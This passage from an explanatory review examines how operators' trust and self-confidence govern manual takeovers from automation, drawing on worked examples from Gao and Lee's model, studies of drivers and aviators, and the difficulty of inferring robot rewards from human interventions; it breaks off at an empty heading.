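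The last parameter, z, is the operator's initial preference. It is positive for someone who leans towards automatic control and negative for someone who leans towards manual. Small initial differences can last, because the first choice affects what the operator learns.

### A fault and a takeover, step by step

Suppose an operator begins with trust of 0.8 and self-confidence of 0.5, both accurate, so P is +0.3 and the automation is on. Let s = 0.5, b₁ = 2 and θ = 0.27, and assume there is no noise. A fault then cuts the automation's capability from 0.8 to 0.2. The operator's capability stays at 0.5, so self-confidence doesn't change.

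On the first step, the belief about the automation falls halfway from 0.8 to 0.2, which is 0.5. Trust moves halfway from 0.8 to this new belief, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. Preference is 0.65 − 0.5 = 0.15, and the operator leaves the automation on. Repeating the calculation gives these values:

| Step | Belief about the automation | Trust | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8000 | 0.8000 | +0.3000 |
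| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.6500 | +0.1500 |
| 2 | 0.3500 | 0.5000 | 0.0000 |
| 3 | 0.2750 | 0.3875 | −0.1125 |
| 4 | 0.2375 | 0.3125 | −0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.2188 | 0.2656 | −0.2344 |
| 6 | 0.2094 | 0.2375 | −0.2625 |
| 7 | 0.2047 | 0.2211 | −0.2789 |

The operator takes over at step 7, when preference first drops below −0.27. The automation has been worse than the operator since the fault began, and self-confidence has exceeded trust since step 3, so the simple rule, which has no threshold, would put the switch four steps too early. At step 6, an observer would see the operator leave the faulty controller on, even though the operator already believed, almost correctly, that its capability was only 0.21.

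### When nobody can see that the machine works again

Suppose someone repairs the automation as soon as the operator takes over, restoring its capability to 0.8. What happens next depends on whether the operator can judge the automation while it is off.

Gao and Lee call automation mode-independent if people can judge it without relying on it. Their example is radar in air traffic control, because controllers can see how the radar is working even when they don't accept its information. A photocopier's automatic sorter is mode-dependent, because people can only find out whether it sorts properly by using it.

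If the operator can observe the repaired automation, belief rises on the first step from 0.2047 to 0.2047 + ½ × (0.8 − 0.2047) = 0.5023. Trust rises to 0.3617, and preference is −0.138. Over the next six steps, preference rises to +0.006, +0.116, +0.189, +0.235, +0.263 and +0.279. It passes +0.27 on the seventh step after the repair, and the operator switches back to automatic.

If the operator can't observe the automation, the repair doesn't change what they believe. With b₀ = 50, the first step raises belief from 0.2047 to 0.2047 + (1/50) × (0.8 − 0.2047) = 0.2166. After seven steps, when the other operator has already returned to automation, trust is still only 0.27. Trust takes 35 steps to reach the level of self-confidence, and the operator doesn't return until step 149, more than 20 times as long as the other operator took.

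Even then, the operator returns because they have gradually drifted back to a favourable first impression, not because of the repair. If the fault were still there, they would return on the same step, discover the fault again and take over seven steps later.

The operator's initial belief can therefore determine whether they ever return to automatic control. This operator started with a belief of 0.8. Someone who started at 0.75 would also take over after the fault but would never go back, because their trust could recover only to 0.75 and their preference only to +0.25. They might still be working by hand years later with a capability of 0.5, even though the controller's capability is 0.8.

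Distrust can thus persist because it leads people to stop using the automation, so they don't see the evidence that would restore their trust. Excessive trust is easier to correct in this model, because an operator who relies on bad automation keeps seeing what it does. But that only helps if the display is clear, and a serious accident may happen before the operator's trust falls.

Low self-confidence can persist in the same way, because an operator who always leaves the controller on has no chance to discover that they could do the job well.

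The figure of 149 steps assumes no noise. With noise, a chance rise in trust or fall in self-confidence could push preference over the threshold much sooner. The operator would then see the automation working, and trust would recover quickly. Requiring operators to try the automatic mode now and then would have a similar effect, as would showing them what the controller would do if it were on.

Gao and Lee simulated both kinds of automation and found the same contrast. They suggest it may help explain why experiments disagree about recovery. Lee and Moray found that trust in an automatic pump did not fully recover when its reliability improved, but participants in studies by Riley (1994) and by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) resumed using automation without delay once it recovered. The explanation is plausible, but Gao and Lee offered it after the results were known, and the studies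 differed in other ways too. A proper test would give people the same automation and vary only whether they could see its performance while it was off.

The colour experiments show that seeing the automation's output may not be enough to restore trust. Participants in Rittenberg and colleagues' study saw the aid's recommendation on every trial, yet those who started with the 50% aid did not regain trust as it became perfect. In Gao and Lee's terms, b₁ may have been very high, because the recommendation was visible but its accuracy was not. A bad start may also make people discount later evidence, which the model does not allow for. The model treats good and bad evidence alike, so trust in the example took seven steps to bring about a takeover and another seven to reverse it.

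### Comparing the simulation with real operators

Gao and Lee tested the model on all-or-nothing data from 24 juice-plant operators in a 2002 study by See. Some operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, while others heard unrelated noise. On one day, faults of increasing size affected automatic control, and on another they affected manual control. Half of the operators had the automatic faults first. The two kinds of sound and two orders of faults made four conditions.

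The simulation covered 28 trials with 100 artificial operators. Gao and Lee calculated the capabilities from the faults that the experimenters had introduced. Every trial started in automatic control, so even the most distrustful operator saw the automation operate every four minutes. Gao and Lee therefore treated the automation as observable throughout, but assumed that operators could judge their manual skill only by using it.

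For each trial, Gao and Lee compared how real and simulated operators were distributed by the share of time they spent in automatic control. When automatic faults came first, the model accounted for 74% of the variance with unrelated noise and 77% with the informative sound. When manual faults came first, it accounted for 77% with the noise and 79% with the sound.

They chose the parameters partly by established rules and partly by searching for values that fitted these same data. They also reported how the fit in the last condition changed when they altered one parameter at a time, which is more informative than the headline figures:

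| Parameter | Value used | Variance accounted for at other values |
|---|---|---|
| b₁, clarity of the display | 2 | 80% at 1; 35% at 100 |
| s, speed at which trust and self-confidence follow beliefs | 0.5 | 38% at 0; 77% at 1 |
| θ, switching threshold | 0.27 | 6% at 0; 4% at 0.7 |
| z, initial preference | 0.3 | 75% at −0.8; 77% at 0; 29% at 0.8 |
| Size of the noise | 0.1 | 48% at 0; 65% at 1 |

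(Gao and Lee give the noise figures as variances, but their formula produces a threshold of 0.27 only if 0.1 is the standard deviation.)

The threshold matters most. Without it, simulated operators kept switching modes within a trial, which real operators rarely did. With a threshold of 0.7, the simulated operators never changed their first choice.

At s = 0, simulated operators ignored capability and, after the first few trials, were equally likely to choose either mode. The simulation still explained 38% of the variance, nearly half of what the full model explained. Much of the fit must therefore come from reproducing the all-or-nothing pattern, which doesn't require operators to respond to the faults.

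More surprisingly, the model did almost as well without inertia, at s = 1, where trust follows belief without any lag, as it did at 0.5. With a perfectly clear display, it did slightly better than with the value Gao and Lee chose. The operators' choices of mode are therefore weak evidence that trust itself has inertia, though their ratings are better evidence. In the condition with sound and manual faults first, the model's trust correlated at 0.90 with the average ratings of six people, and its self-confidence at 0.86. With noise instead of sound, the correlation for self-confidence was only 0.47, largely because one person's self-confidence collapsed when the fault began.

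The results for z match what the model implies about beliefs that people can't check. A strong initial bias towards manual control barely affected the fit, because simulated operators who doubted the automation at first could see how it performed. A strong initial bias towards automatic control reduced the fit to 29%, because operators who doubted their own skill at first could correct that belief only by working by hand.

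The data were a poor test of what happens to trust while automation is out of sight, because the operators saw the automation at the start of every trial. Changing b₀ from 50 to 1 or to ten billion made the fit about 5% worse in one condition and no worse in the other three. The long wait in the worked example is therefore a prediction of the model that See's experiment couldn't have confirmed.

Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not enough to test the model, which also needs data from other kinds of task. They also point out that a single number is a crude description of capability. An autopilot may be excellent in calm air and poor in a storm, so an operator who takes over only in storms may still trust it as much as before in other conditions.

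They also plotted the probability of automatic control against trust minus self-confidence and fitted a logit curve, as earlier researchers had done for real operators. The curve's slope was 5.13, and automatic and manual control were equally likely at a difference of −0.09. The curve gives a 61% chance of automatic control when trust and self-confidence are equal, 88% when trust is 0.3 higher, and 25% when it is 0.3 lower.

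Gao and Lee fitted the curve to the simulation's output, where it accounted for 97% of the variance (R² = 0.97). But the model's threshold and random noise would tend to produce that shape whether or not real operators make decisions that way.

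## How well the rule predicts what operators do

Gao and Lee tested their model on people running the juice plant, the kind of task from which Lee and Moray had derived the rule. In other tasks, the link between how people rate automation and how they use it has usually been weaker. Ratings predict poorly which of two people will use an aid, but they are better at predicting how a whole group's use changes from one task to another and, for some people, when they will take over.

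### Trust on its own

Patton reviewed 14 articles that measured both how much people trusted an automatic aid and how much they depended on it. The articles contained 25 correlations between the two, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71. Patton puts the average at 0.15 in one place and 0.13 in another. At either figure, trust accounts for only about 2% of the variation in how much people depended on the aid.

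The highest correlation comes from Muir and Moray's second experiment, which had six participants. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be anything from −0.24 to 0.97. Most of the other studies measured how often people agreed with an aid's advice, not whether they took over. Only six of the 25 correlations concern people's use of an automatic system, and those six average even lower, at 0.07.

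Trust was more closely related to how much people watched the automation. More trusting people watched it less, as Muir and Moray had found in the milk plant. The correlation averaged −0.31 after Patton excluded a study in which people had to click to see more information. But that average comes from two studies with a total of 41 people, so it is not much more certain than the others.

### One person over time, and many people at once

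These correlations compare different people. They don't show whether a change in one person's trust changes what that person does, and that question can have the opposite answer.

Suppose three operators each leave the controller on for an extra 10% of the time whenever their trust rises by a point. Their average trust is 5, 6 and 7, and their average use is 60%, 40% and 60%, respectively. Trust predicts each operator's use perfectly from trial to trial, but the correlation between average trust and average use across the three operators is zero.

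This can happen whenever people differ in something besides trust. One operator may be more skilled at manual control, another may never give a rating below 5, and a third may dislike automation. Such differences stay much the same from trial to trial, so they make comparisons between people less clear without changing the pattern within each person.

Patton lists three correlations between trust and use of automation for the 18 people in Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment, and all three are negative. Yet the equation Lee and Moray published two years later fitted operators' behaviour closely, partly because its terms for individual bias and past use account for differences between operators.

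A correlation can mislead in the other direction too, as it did with Jieun Lee's students, most of whom never changed mode.

### Three experiments with self-confidence added

Patton went on to run three experiments in which people rated both their trust and their self-confidence and could choose whether to have help.

About 150 students took part in the first study. A truck slowly filled with packages on one half of the screen, and the students had three seconds to dispatch it once it was full. On the other half, they matched four-letter barcodes. An automatic alert told them when to dispatch the truck, though in every 15 trucks it missed one and gave one false alarm. The students worked with the alert and without it, and then chose whether to have it on for another block of trials. They made this choice twice, once with easy barcodes and once with hard ones.

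Students who never used the alert trusted it less than the others did and were more confident in themselves. The amount by which self-confidence exceeded trust separated the groups most clearly. It was by far the largest among students who never used the alert, smaller among those who used it once, and smallest among those who used it both times.

The rule predicts that order, but not the point at which students switched. On average, they rated their self-confidence about one point higher than their trust on a ten-point scale, yet they turned the alert on more than half of the time. If they had simply followed the higher rating, they would probably have left it off most of the time.

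In the second experiment, 50 people searched among 5 to 20 moving ships for the one that was hunting or shadowing their own. An aid trained by machine learning highlighted the suspects. People identified the right ship and its behaviour on 43% of trials with the aid and 26% without it. In eight later trials, they could choose whether to turn the aid on. The trust difference correlated at 0.27 with how often they turned it on, and trust alone at 0.25. Patton counts this as support for the rule, but neither correlation was statistically significant.

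People who did worse without the aid did not use it more often (the correlation between unaided performance and use was 0.007). Patton cites the same result from two earlier sets of experiments, by de Vries and colleagues on route planning and by Victor Riley in the 1990s. Riley found that use depended on people's self-confidence, which did not accurately reflect their competence. These results are at least consistent with the idea that people act on their beliefs about their skill, regardless of their actual skill.

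The third experiment used the same task with 86 new people and 2, 15 or 28 ships. This time the trust difference correlated with use at 0.32, which was clearly significant and accounts for about 10% of the variance. Self-confidence alone correlated at −0.28 (8%) and trust alone at 0.12 (1%), so the trust difference predicted use only slightly better than self-confidence did. Lee and Moray's equation gives the two ratings equal weight, but these data suggest that self-confidence should count for more.

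The averages for each number of ships fit the rule much better than the individuals do:

| Ships on the screen | Trust minus self-confidence | Choices to use the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.11 | 45% |
| 15 | +0.97 | 78% |
| 28 | +1.18 | 83% |

When people were about equally sure of themselves and the aid, they used it about half the time. A logit curve drawn through the first two rows has its midpoint at a difference of 0.04, almost exactly where the simple rule puts it, and predicts 82.5% for the third row. This is a weak test because the third row is so close to the second. But averaging over dozens of people cancels out most of the personal quirks that make individuals hard to predict.

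The number of ships may also have affected use directly. When Patton added it to a regression with the ratings, it predicted use independently of self-confidence, and trust was no longer a significant predictor. People could see their scores, so they may have used the aid more because they were getting more answers wrong.

### What the ratings can and cannot show

Subtracting one rating from another produces a noisy measure. Suppose trust and self-confidence correlate at 0.5 and each has a variance of 1, of which 0.8 reflects real differences between people and 0.2 is noise. The variance of the difference is then 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 1. The noise from the two ratings adds up to 0.4, so 60% of the variance in the difference is real, compared with 80% for each rating.

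Noise of this kind makes correlations look smaller than they are, but it can't explain most of the weakness. With the figures in the example, correcting for it would raise Patton's correlation from 0.32 to 0.41, which would still account for only 17% of the variance. Patton also tried to avoid the subtraction by asking people directly whether they or the automation were better at the task, but their answers correlated with use at only 0.24.

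The timing of the ratings is a bigger worry. Patton collected the ratings after people had chosen, to avoid making them think about trust while they were deciding. But the choice can then affect the rating. Someone who has just done a block by hand may feel more confident because of the practice, while someone who has just used the aid may have come to trust it or may want to justify having used it.

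Using an assistant may have a large effect on how much people trust it. Williams and colleagues had 340 people play a computer game with an optional assistant and rate their trust in it after each round. After adjusting for performance and self-confidence, trust was almost 29 points higher on a 100-point scale after rounds with the assistant on. Some of that difference must arise because people who trust the assistant turn it on, but ratings made after the choice can't show how much.

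### Advice is not control

All of Patton's aids gave advice and left the person to act on it. Someone who turned on the dispatch alert still dispatched every truck and could ignore the alert at any time. With a pump controller, by contrast, either the person or the machine sets the flow.

An aid can improve a person's accuracy even if it is less accurate than they are. Suppose someone deciding whether a faint signal is present is right 84% of the time alone. According to standard signal detection theory, an aid that is right only 69% of the time can raise their accuracy to 87% if its errors are independent of theirs and it reports a confidence level with each judgment. This person should therefore use the aid even though they should trust themselves more.

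The best-known counterexample to the rule comes from Wiczorek and Meyer (2019), who gave people a signal detection task with an automatic aid. People who trusted the aid less than they trusted themselves still relied on it to some extent, although the rule predicts that they would work alone. In this experiment, trust predicted reliance but self-confidence did not.

Patton attributes the result to individual differences and says it shows only that the rule is an imperfect predictor. A better defence is that the rule applies only to a choice between the machine working alone and the person working alone. When the machine only advises, people choose between working with advice and working without it, and a person can sensibly take advice from something they trust less than themselves. The same reasoning would explain why Patton's students turned on an alert they trusted less than their own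 judgement. It also means that much of the recent evidence for and against the rule is weak evidence about takeovers.

### When trust and self-confidence affect each other

Lee and Moray's equation treats trust and self-confidence as separate quantities. Williams and colleagues suspected that each affects the other, and built a model that allows for this.

In their game, players steered a penguin across the screen with a mouse, trying to finish quickly and avoid six obstacles. Before each of ten rounds, they could turn on an "automation assistant", which only multiplied their mouse movements by a fixed factor between 0.7 and 1.5. A low factor helped players who tended to oversteer, but it hindered other players. The factor changed after the fifth round to make players reconsider their opinions of the assistant.

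The model assumes that each player's trust and self-confidence are either high or low, and that nobody can observe them directly. It infers them from the player's choices and ratings of self-confidence. After each round, the chance that either belief changes depends on both beliefs, on whether the player did better or worse than before, and on how the assistant was set. The beliefs then determine the probability that the player uses the assistant:

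| Trust | Self-confidence | Simple rule | Probability of using the assistant in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | High | Off | 10% |
| High | Low | On | About 50% |
| Low | Low | Undecided | 51% |
| High | High | Undecided | 89% |

The rule correctly predicts the first row. In the second row, it predicts that players will use the assistant, but the model's estimated probability of use is close to 50%. The rule makes no prediction for the last row, because high trust and high self-confidence cancel out, yet players in that row nearly always used the assistant.

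Williams and colleagues compared how well the model and the difference between players' ratings of trust and self-confidence predicted use of the assistant. They used the area under the curve, which is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a randomly chosen round in which a player used the assistant than to one in which a player did not. Random guessing gets 0.5. The difference in ratings got 0.58, and the model got 0.72.

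The comparison favors the model. Williams and colleagues fitted its 152 parameters to the same 340 players, and it also uses scores, the assistant's settings and the players' earlier choices, while the rule uses only the two ratings. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the figures alone don't show which feature of their model accounts for the difference. A fairer comparison would have used Lee and Moray's full equation, which includes terms for past use and personal bias.

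The second row of the table is also less secure than it looks. Williams and colleagues fitted the model without trust ratings, then labelled as high trust the hidden states in which players used the assistant more. When self-confidence was low, players used it about equally often in both trust states, so the labels had little basis. And in the players' own ratings, high trust did go with frequent use.

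The last row is better evidence, because players who rated both their trust and their self-confidence highly also used the assistant often. The assistant left the player steering, so players could trust it and still be confident in themselves. The two ratings tended to rise together, by about three points of trust for every ten of self-confidence. When both rise, the difference between them may hardly change, even if the player behaves differently.

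### Drivers

Driving is closer to the original problem, since either the car or the driver is steering. Most studies of drivers have measured trust but not self-confidence, so they test only half of the rule.

In *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust*, Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues (2021) showed 100 people online videos of a self-driving car approaching a pedestrian, an obstacle or an oncoming truck. Each person saw nine incidents, said whether they would take over, watched what happened next and rated their trust again. Sheng and colleagues then fitted two models to the decisions. One estimated the chance of a takeover from the type of incident alone, and the other also used the person's current trust.

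The models were compared by log-likelihood, the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities a model gave to the choices people made. A figure closer to zero is better. The model without trust scored −446.83 and the one with trust scored −359.37. Over 900 decisions, including trust raised the typical probability a model gave to a person's choice from 61% to 67%.

Including trust clearly improved the model's fit, but the reason is uncertain. The model without trust gives everyone the same chance of taking over from a car that is approaching a pedestrian. Some people are surely more inclined to take over than others, and those people probably also report less trust. Adding trust would then improve the fit even if no one's decisions changed when their trust did. A fixed bias for each person, like the one in Lee and Moray's equation, might have improved it as much. The takeovers were also imaginary,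 so nobody risked anything by leaving the car in control.

A second experiment by Sheng and colleagues is more informative because it changed what people experienced. Twenty-two people rode in a driving simulator, 11 on each of two routes. One route had the truck first, then the obstacle, then the pedestrian, and the other reversed the order. The car could handle all of them. People who met the pedestrian last, after seeing the car handle easier incidents, took over less. The sample was small, but the result is what one would expect if takeovers depend on trust that builds up along the way.

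Early experience can continue to affect takeovers after trust has changed. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Ayoub, Avetisyan and colleagues (2021) first showed 42 students ten videos in which an automated car either always succeeded or always failed. The students then watched 20 more, in which the car failed once, four times or six times. Their trust ratings quickly adjusted to the car's new accuracy, but their decisions about taking over did not, and still depended on whether the first ten videos had shown successes or failures.

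So two people could give the same trust rating and make different choices because of what they saw earlier. The inertia that Gao and Lee's thresholds produce can't explain this, because the students in Ayoub and colleagues' study made a new choice for each video and had no current mode to stay in. Some other effect of the first ten videos must have carried over.

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025) look most closely at individual drivers, in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with several construction zones and could turn the automation on or off as they liked. When they stopped at junctions, they rated their trust, their workload and the risk of an accident. Jeevanandam and Jain built a separate 12-parameter model for each driver. In each model, the automation is on if the driver's trust is above a personal threshold,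 perceived risk is below another, or workload is above a third. Otherwise the driver has control.

Personal thresholds deal with the main problem in comparing people, which is that a trust rating means little by itself. A rating of 60 suggests that a takeover is close if the driver has tended to take over below 55. For most drivers, changes of mode followed trust, perceived risk or both. Workload mattered for only one driver, perhaps because nobody had a second task.

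The models predicted the mode correctly more than 80% of the time for 13 of the 16 drivers. For three of those 13, however, the model never predicted a switch, and it was accurate because those drivers rarely or never changed mode.

Jeevanandam and Jain then ran a harder test on the seven drivers whose models fitted best. They re-estimated the parameters from the first half of the drive and used them to predict the second. Accuracy stayed above 80% for four drivers and fell to 67%, 41% and 36% for the other three. For one driver, the model predicted all three takeovers in the second half after about five minutes of data. Predictions like these matter most, but this result comes from a single driver.

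### Stakes and time pressure

People also decide whether to take over based on how serious a mistake would be. In both of Sheng and colleagues' experiments, they took over most often for pedestrians and least often for the oncoming truck, which only required the car to stay in its lane. In the simulator, nobody took over for the truck.

Their model without trust, for example, gives 3 points if the car handles a pedestrian safely and −9 if it fails, but 1 and 0 for the truck. Suppose a driver believes the car has a 70% chance of handling either. Leaving the car in control is then worth 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 9 = −0.6 with the pedestrian and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 with the truck. The model's S-shaped curve converts these values into a 65% chance of a takeover for the pedestrian and 33% for the truck, even though the driver has the same confidence in the car both times.

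Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) measured such values directly in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*. They asked 315 people in China to imagine a car that advises them whether to avoid another vehicle, and to rate each outcome from −10 to 10. When the car correctly advised avoiding the vehicle, participants rated doing so 5.57 on average and failing to do so −3.96. When it correctly advised that avoidance was unnecessary, they rated carrying on 2.77 and avoiding the vehicle 0.25.

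If the car signals that no avoidance is needed and its advice is right 90% of the time, following it is worth 0.9 × 2.77 − 0.1 × 3.96 = 2.10, and avoiding anyway is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78. If the advice is right only 60% of the time, following it is worth 0.08 and avoiding is worth 2.38. The best choice changes at an accuracy of about 79%. Between 50% and 79%, a driver should override the advice even though it is more likely right than wrong, because a collision is so much worse than a needless manoeuvre.

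In a simulator experiment, 54 people had as much time as they wanted to decide, and the value of their choices was only about 15% below the best possible. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of rational decisions. But the car's advice in their experiment was 60%, 90% or 99% accurate, and at the two higher levels anyone who always followed it would have made the best choice every time.

Zhang and colleagues gave another 54 people less time, and these people tended to make the cautious choice whatever the car advised. This fits Riley's warning about fast decisions. A driver with half a second may have no time to compare the car's ability with their own, so a takeover may be little evidence of what they believe about either.

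### Workload

The evidence on whether people use automation more when they have more to do depends on which task gets harder. Riley found that difficulty had no effect on whether people turned automation on, but he changed many conditions at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. Patton's students were no more likely to use the dispatch alert when the barcodes became harder to match, but matching barcodes was a separate task that the alert didn't directly help with. When more ships made the automated task itself much harder, people used the aid more.

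Workload and trust diverged most clearly in a US Army study, *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025). Seventeen active-duty military aviators ran four tasks at once on a computer and could automate any of them, either on their own initiative or when prompted. The automation was 70% reliable on some trials and 90% on others.

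Neither the aviators' general tendency to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system predicted how much they used it. Their task and workload mattered more. They were more likely to hand over tracking and resource management, the two tasks that changed most from moment to moment, and more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. Using the automation raised their scores but did not reduce their perceived workload.

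Ranes and colleagues studied only 17 people, so they could easily have missed a modest effect of trust. They also didn't measure self-confidence. An aviator who trusts the automation equally on every task may keep the tasks that are easy to do manually and give it the rest, which is what the rule predicts for someone whose self-confidence varies from task to task. The study is good evidence against predicting operators' choices from trust ratings alone, but much weaker evidence about whether the difference between trust and self-confidence predicts them.

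### Cost, habit and responsibility

Taking manual control also requires effort. The operator has to notice what the process is doing, find the right controls and perhaps drop another job. If that effort is equivalent to one point on the rating scale, an operator who rates their trust at 6 and their self-confidence at 6.5 should leave the automation on, even though they think they could do slightly better by hand.

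The effort of switching has the same effect as Gao and Lee's threshold. An operator who stays in automatic because switching is a nuisance looks just like one who is waiting to be sure. Training might help to tell them apart, since it should make switching easier. Patton cites a 1995 experiment by Harris and colleagues in which people with seven hours of training changed the level of automation more often than newcomers did. But training also changes self-confidence, so this result only suggests that the effort of switching matters.

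The order in which people learn a task can also affect how much they use an aid. In Patton's first experiment, students who began by hand later used the alert more than those who began with it. The two groups had almost the same average gap between self-confidence and trust, so the rule can't explain the difference. Patton guesses that people notice how much an aid helps if they have first managed without it.

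Some people use automation so that they can do something else. Patton gives the example of a driver who turns on the car's automation in order to eat breakfast. That driver may be sure of driving better than the car and still prefer a slightly worse ride with both hands free. An experiment that gives people only one task cannot capture this motive.

Responsibility probably pushes operators the other way, towards manual control. Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan's pasteurisation experiment hints at this, but there is little other direct evidence. A driver who expects to be held responsible for a crash, whether or not they were steering, may take over near a pedestrian even when they think the car would do just as well.

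## What a takeover can and cannot reveal about rewards

Trust, self-confidence, stakes, effort, habit and fear of blame all affect whether a person takes manual control. A takeover shows only their combined effect. A designer who wants a system to learn rewards from takeovers has to infer one of these causes from that combined effect.

### A takeover as a choice

Suppose a robot arm carries glasses across a restaurant kitchen while a person supervises and can steer it by hand at any time. Let q_A be the operator's estimate of the chance that the robot delivers a glass safely, and q_M their estimate of the chance that they would do so themselves. A broken glass costs L, and taking over costs c in effort and lost time. An operator who leaves the robot alone expects to lose (1 − q_A) × L, and one who takes over expects to lose (1 − q_M) × L + c. Taking over therefore looks better when

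(q_M − q_A) × L > c

In general terms, the operator takes over when the perceived gain from doing so exceeds the takeover cost. The perceived gain is the value the operator believes manual control has, minus the value they believe automatic control has.

Dividing both sides by L gives q_M − q_A > c/L, which looks like the rule from the pasteurisation plant with a threshold added. This threshold falls as more is at stake. If c is 2, it is 0.1 for a glass worth 20 and 0.02 for one worth 100. Gao and Lee suggest the opposite, that important or risky decisions have a higher threshold because people deliberate longer over them. The drivers who took over most often when a pedestrian was in the way fit the falling threshold better.

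Substituting trust for q_A and self-confidence for q_M is a modelling assumption. A trust rating of 8 out of 10 need not mean that the operator expects 80 successes in 100, and nobody has shown that operators use the scale that way. Even in Gao and Lee's model, trust lags behind the operator's belief about capability. The percentages in the rest of this section are the chances of success the operator believes in, which an experimenter would have to ask about or infer separately.

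Real operators are also less consistent than the inequality. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a method for training robots from interventions, use a probability instead:

P(takeover) = Φ(value of the human's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

Φ is the cumulative normal curve, an S-shaped curve much like the logit. It gives a 50% chance of stepping in when the perceived gain equals the cost, and 84% when the gain is one unit higher. The operator has to decide before seeing what the robot does, so the expected value depends on their prediction of the robot's action, called their mental model. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's example, a robot moves quickly towards a jar at the edge of a counter. People are more likely to step in if the jar is glass than if it is plastic, even if they expect the same movement.

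The formula is a reasonable guess about how people decide, but *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) points out that Korkmaz and Bıyık did not check whether it matches actual decision-making.

### Different wishes, the same takeovers

Suppose a learner watches an operator for so long that it knows the takeover rate exactly, and the rate is 84%. According to the formula, the perceived gain minus the cost is 1. That is all the takeovers reveal, and each of these four operators would produce it:

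| Believed success of robot | Believed success by hand | Loss if the glass breaks | Dislike of how the robot moves | Takeover cost | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 60 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% | 95% | 20 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 95% | 90% | 20 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

The operator in the top row distrusts the robot. The second cares three times as much about glasses, the third doesn't mind taking over, and the one in the bottom row thinks the robot is the better carrier but hates how it swings its arm.

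Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys their methods alongside those of machine learning, where inferring a reward from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the standard model, the odds of choosing one action over another reveal only the difference between their values. Rawat and Rust calculate that for a person choosing between two actions in each of ten states, complete data on behaviour supply 10 numbers, while the person's rewards, beliefs and patience about the future contain 211 unknowns.

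A learner that only had to predict takeovers could ignore the explanation for them, because every row of the table gives the same prediction. The explanation matters once the learner uses the inferred reward to change what the robot does. The operator in the bottom row would be happier if the robot moved differently, but the operator in the top row would gain nothing from that change and needs either better information about the robot or time to see it work.

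### Blaming a good robot

Carla, an invented operator, supervises a robot that delivers 95% of glasses safely. She would deliver 90% by hand. The penalty is 20 for a broken glass and 2 for taking over. Carla believes the robot succeeds only 80% of the time and she succeeds 95%, so her perceived gain from taking over is 0.15 × 20 = 3. She takes over because this is more than the penalty of 2.

The true gain is (0.90 − 0.95) × 20 = −1, and the takeover cost is 2, so each takeover leaves Carla 3 worse off. Over 100 glasses, the robot would have broken about five, for a loss of 100. Carla takes over all 100 times and breaks about ten, for a loss of 400 including the takeover costs.

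Suppose a learner knows both true success rates, the price of a glass and the cost of taking over, and assumes that Carla knows the success rates too. Economists call this assumption rational expectations, and Rawat and Rust describe it as strong. If Carla's beliefs were accurate, taking over would gain her −1 on glass alone. The learner can explain the takeover only by adding a penalty w for something the robot does, with −1 + w > 2. This requires a penalty above 3, even though Carla has no such dislike.

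This is wrongly blamed behaviour. The learner will penalise whatever it can measure about the robot's conduct, perhaps its speed or route. If a longer route avoids the penalty but wastes time worth 2.5 per glass, the robot will take that route and deliver as many glasses as before.

The result is stranger if the learner can't add a penalty and can change only its estimate of L, the loss from a broken glass. Then −0.05 × L must be greater than 2, so L must be below −40. The learner has to conclude that Carla wants the glass to break and values that at more than 40.

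### Approving a bad robot

Carla later moves to another kitchen. She now knows that she succeeds 90% of the time. The new robot succeeds only 60% of the time, but it looks impressive and she believes it succeeds 95% of the time. Her perceived gain from taking over is (0.90 − 0.95) × 20 = −1, so she leaves it alone. Taking over would actually have gained (0.90 − 0.60) × 20 = 6 for a cost of 2, so she loses 4 on every glass.

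A learner that assumes her beliefs are accurate will infer that the 30-point difference in success was not worth a loss of 2 to her. Then 0.30 × L ≤ 2, so L, the loss from a broken glass, is at most 6.67, which is a third of its true value.

The learner now wrongly treats the robot's behaviour as approved, and its low estimate of L will keep that behaviour from changing. Suppose the robot could raise its success rate to 90% by moving more slowly, with a time penalty of 3. This would reduce the expected loss by 6 per glass, but the learner values the reduction at no more than 2, so it keeps the robot fast and the robot goes on breaking 40 glasses in every 100.

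Wrongly approved behaviour may be the more common problem, since operators leave most machines alone most of the time. Korkmaz and Bıyık argue that learners waste information if they ignore periods without intervention, because choosing not to intervene means that the robot's actions were good enough. Those periods are informative, but they show only that the actions seemed good enough to the operator.

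The two errors also don't cancel if the learner combines the records from both kitchens. If the learner can adjust only L, a value of −50 fits all of them. Carla took over from the robot that rarely broke glasses and let the one that often broke them continue, as someone who wanted broken glass would have done.

Real people make both kinds of error. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise a robot arm that placed coloured shapes in matching holes. People could push the arm to correct it during any of 64 trials. Without corrections, a competent version of the robot would have succeeded in 75% of trials and an incompetent version in 25%. People tended to withhold necessary corrections from the incompetent robot and to give unnecessary ones to the competent robot. Wang and colleagues had expected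 the opposite, because they thought people would trust the competent robot too much and distrust the incompetent one.

One possible reason is tiredness, since the incompetent robot needed 48 corrections and the competent one 16. People may also hold a good robot to a higher standard. Whatever the reason, a learner that adjusted for the misplaced trust the researchers expected would have made its errors worse. Correcting for bias in operators' judgements requires knowing its direction.

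### Why more takeovers do not help

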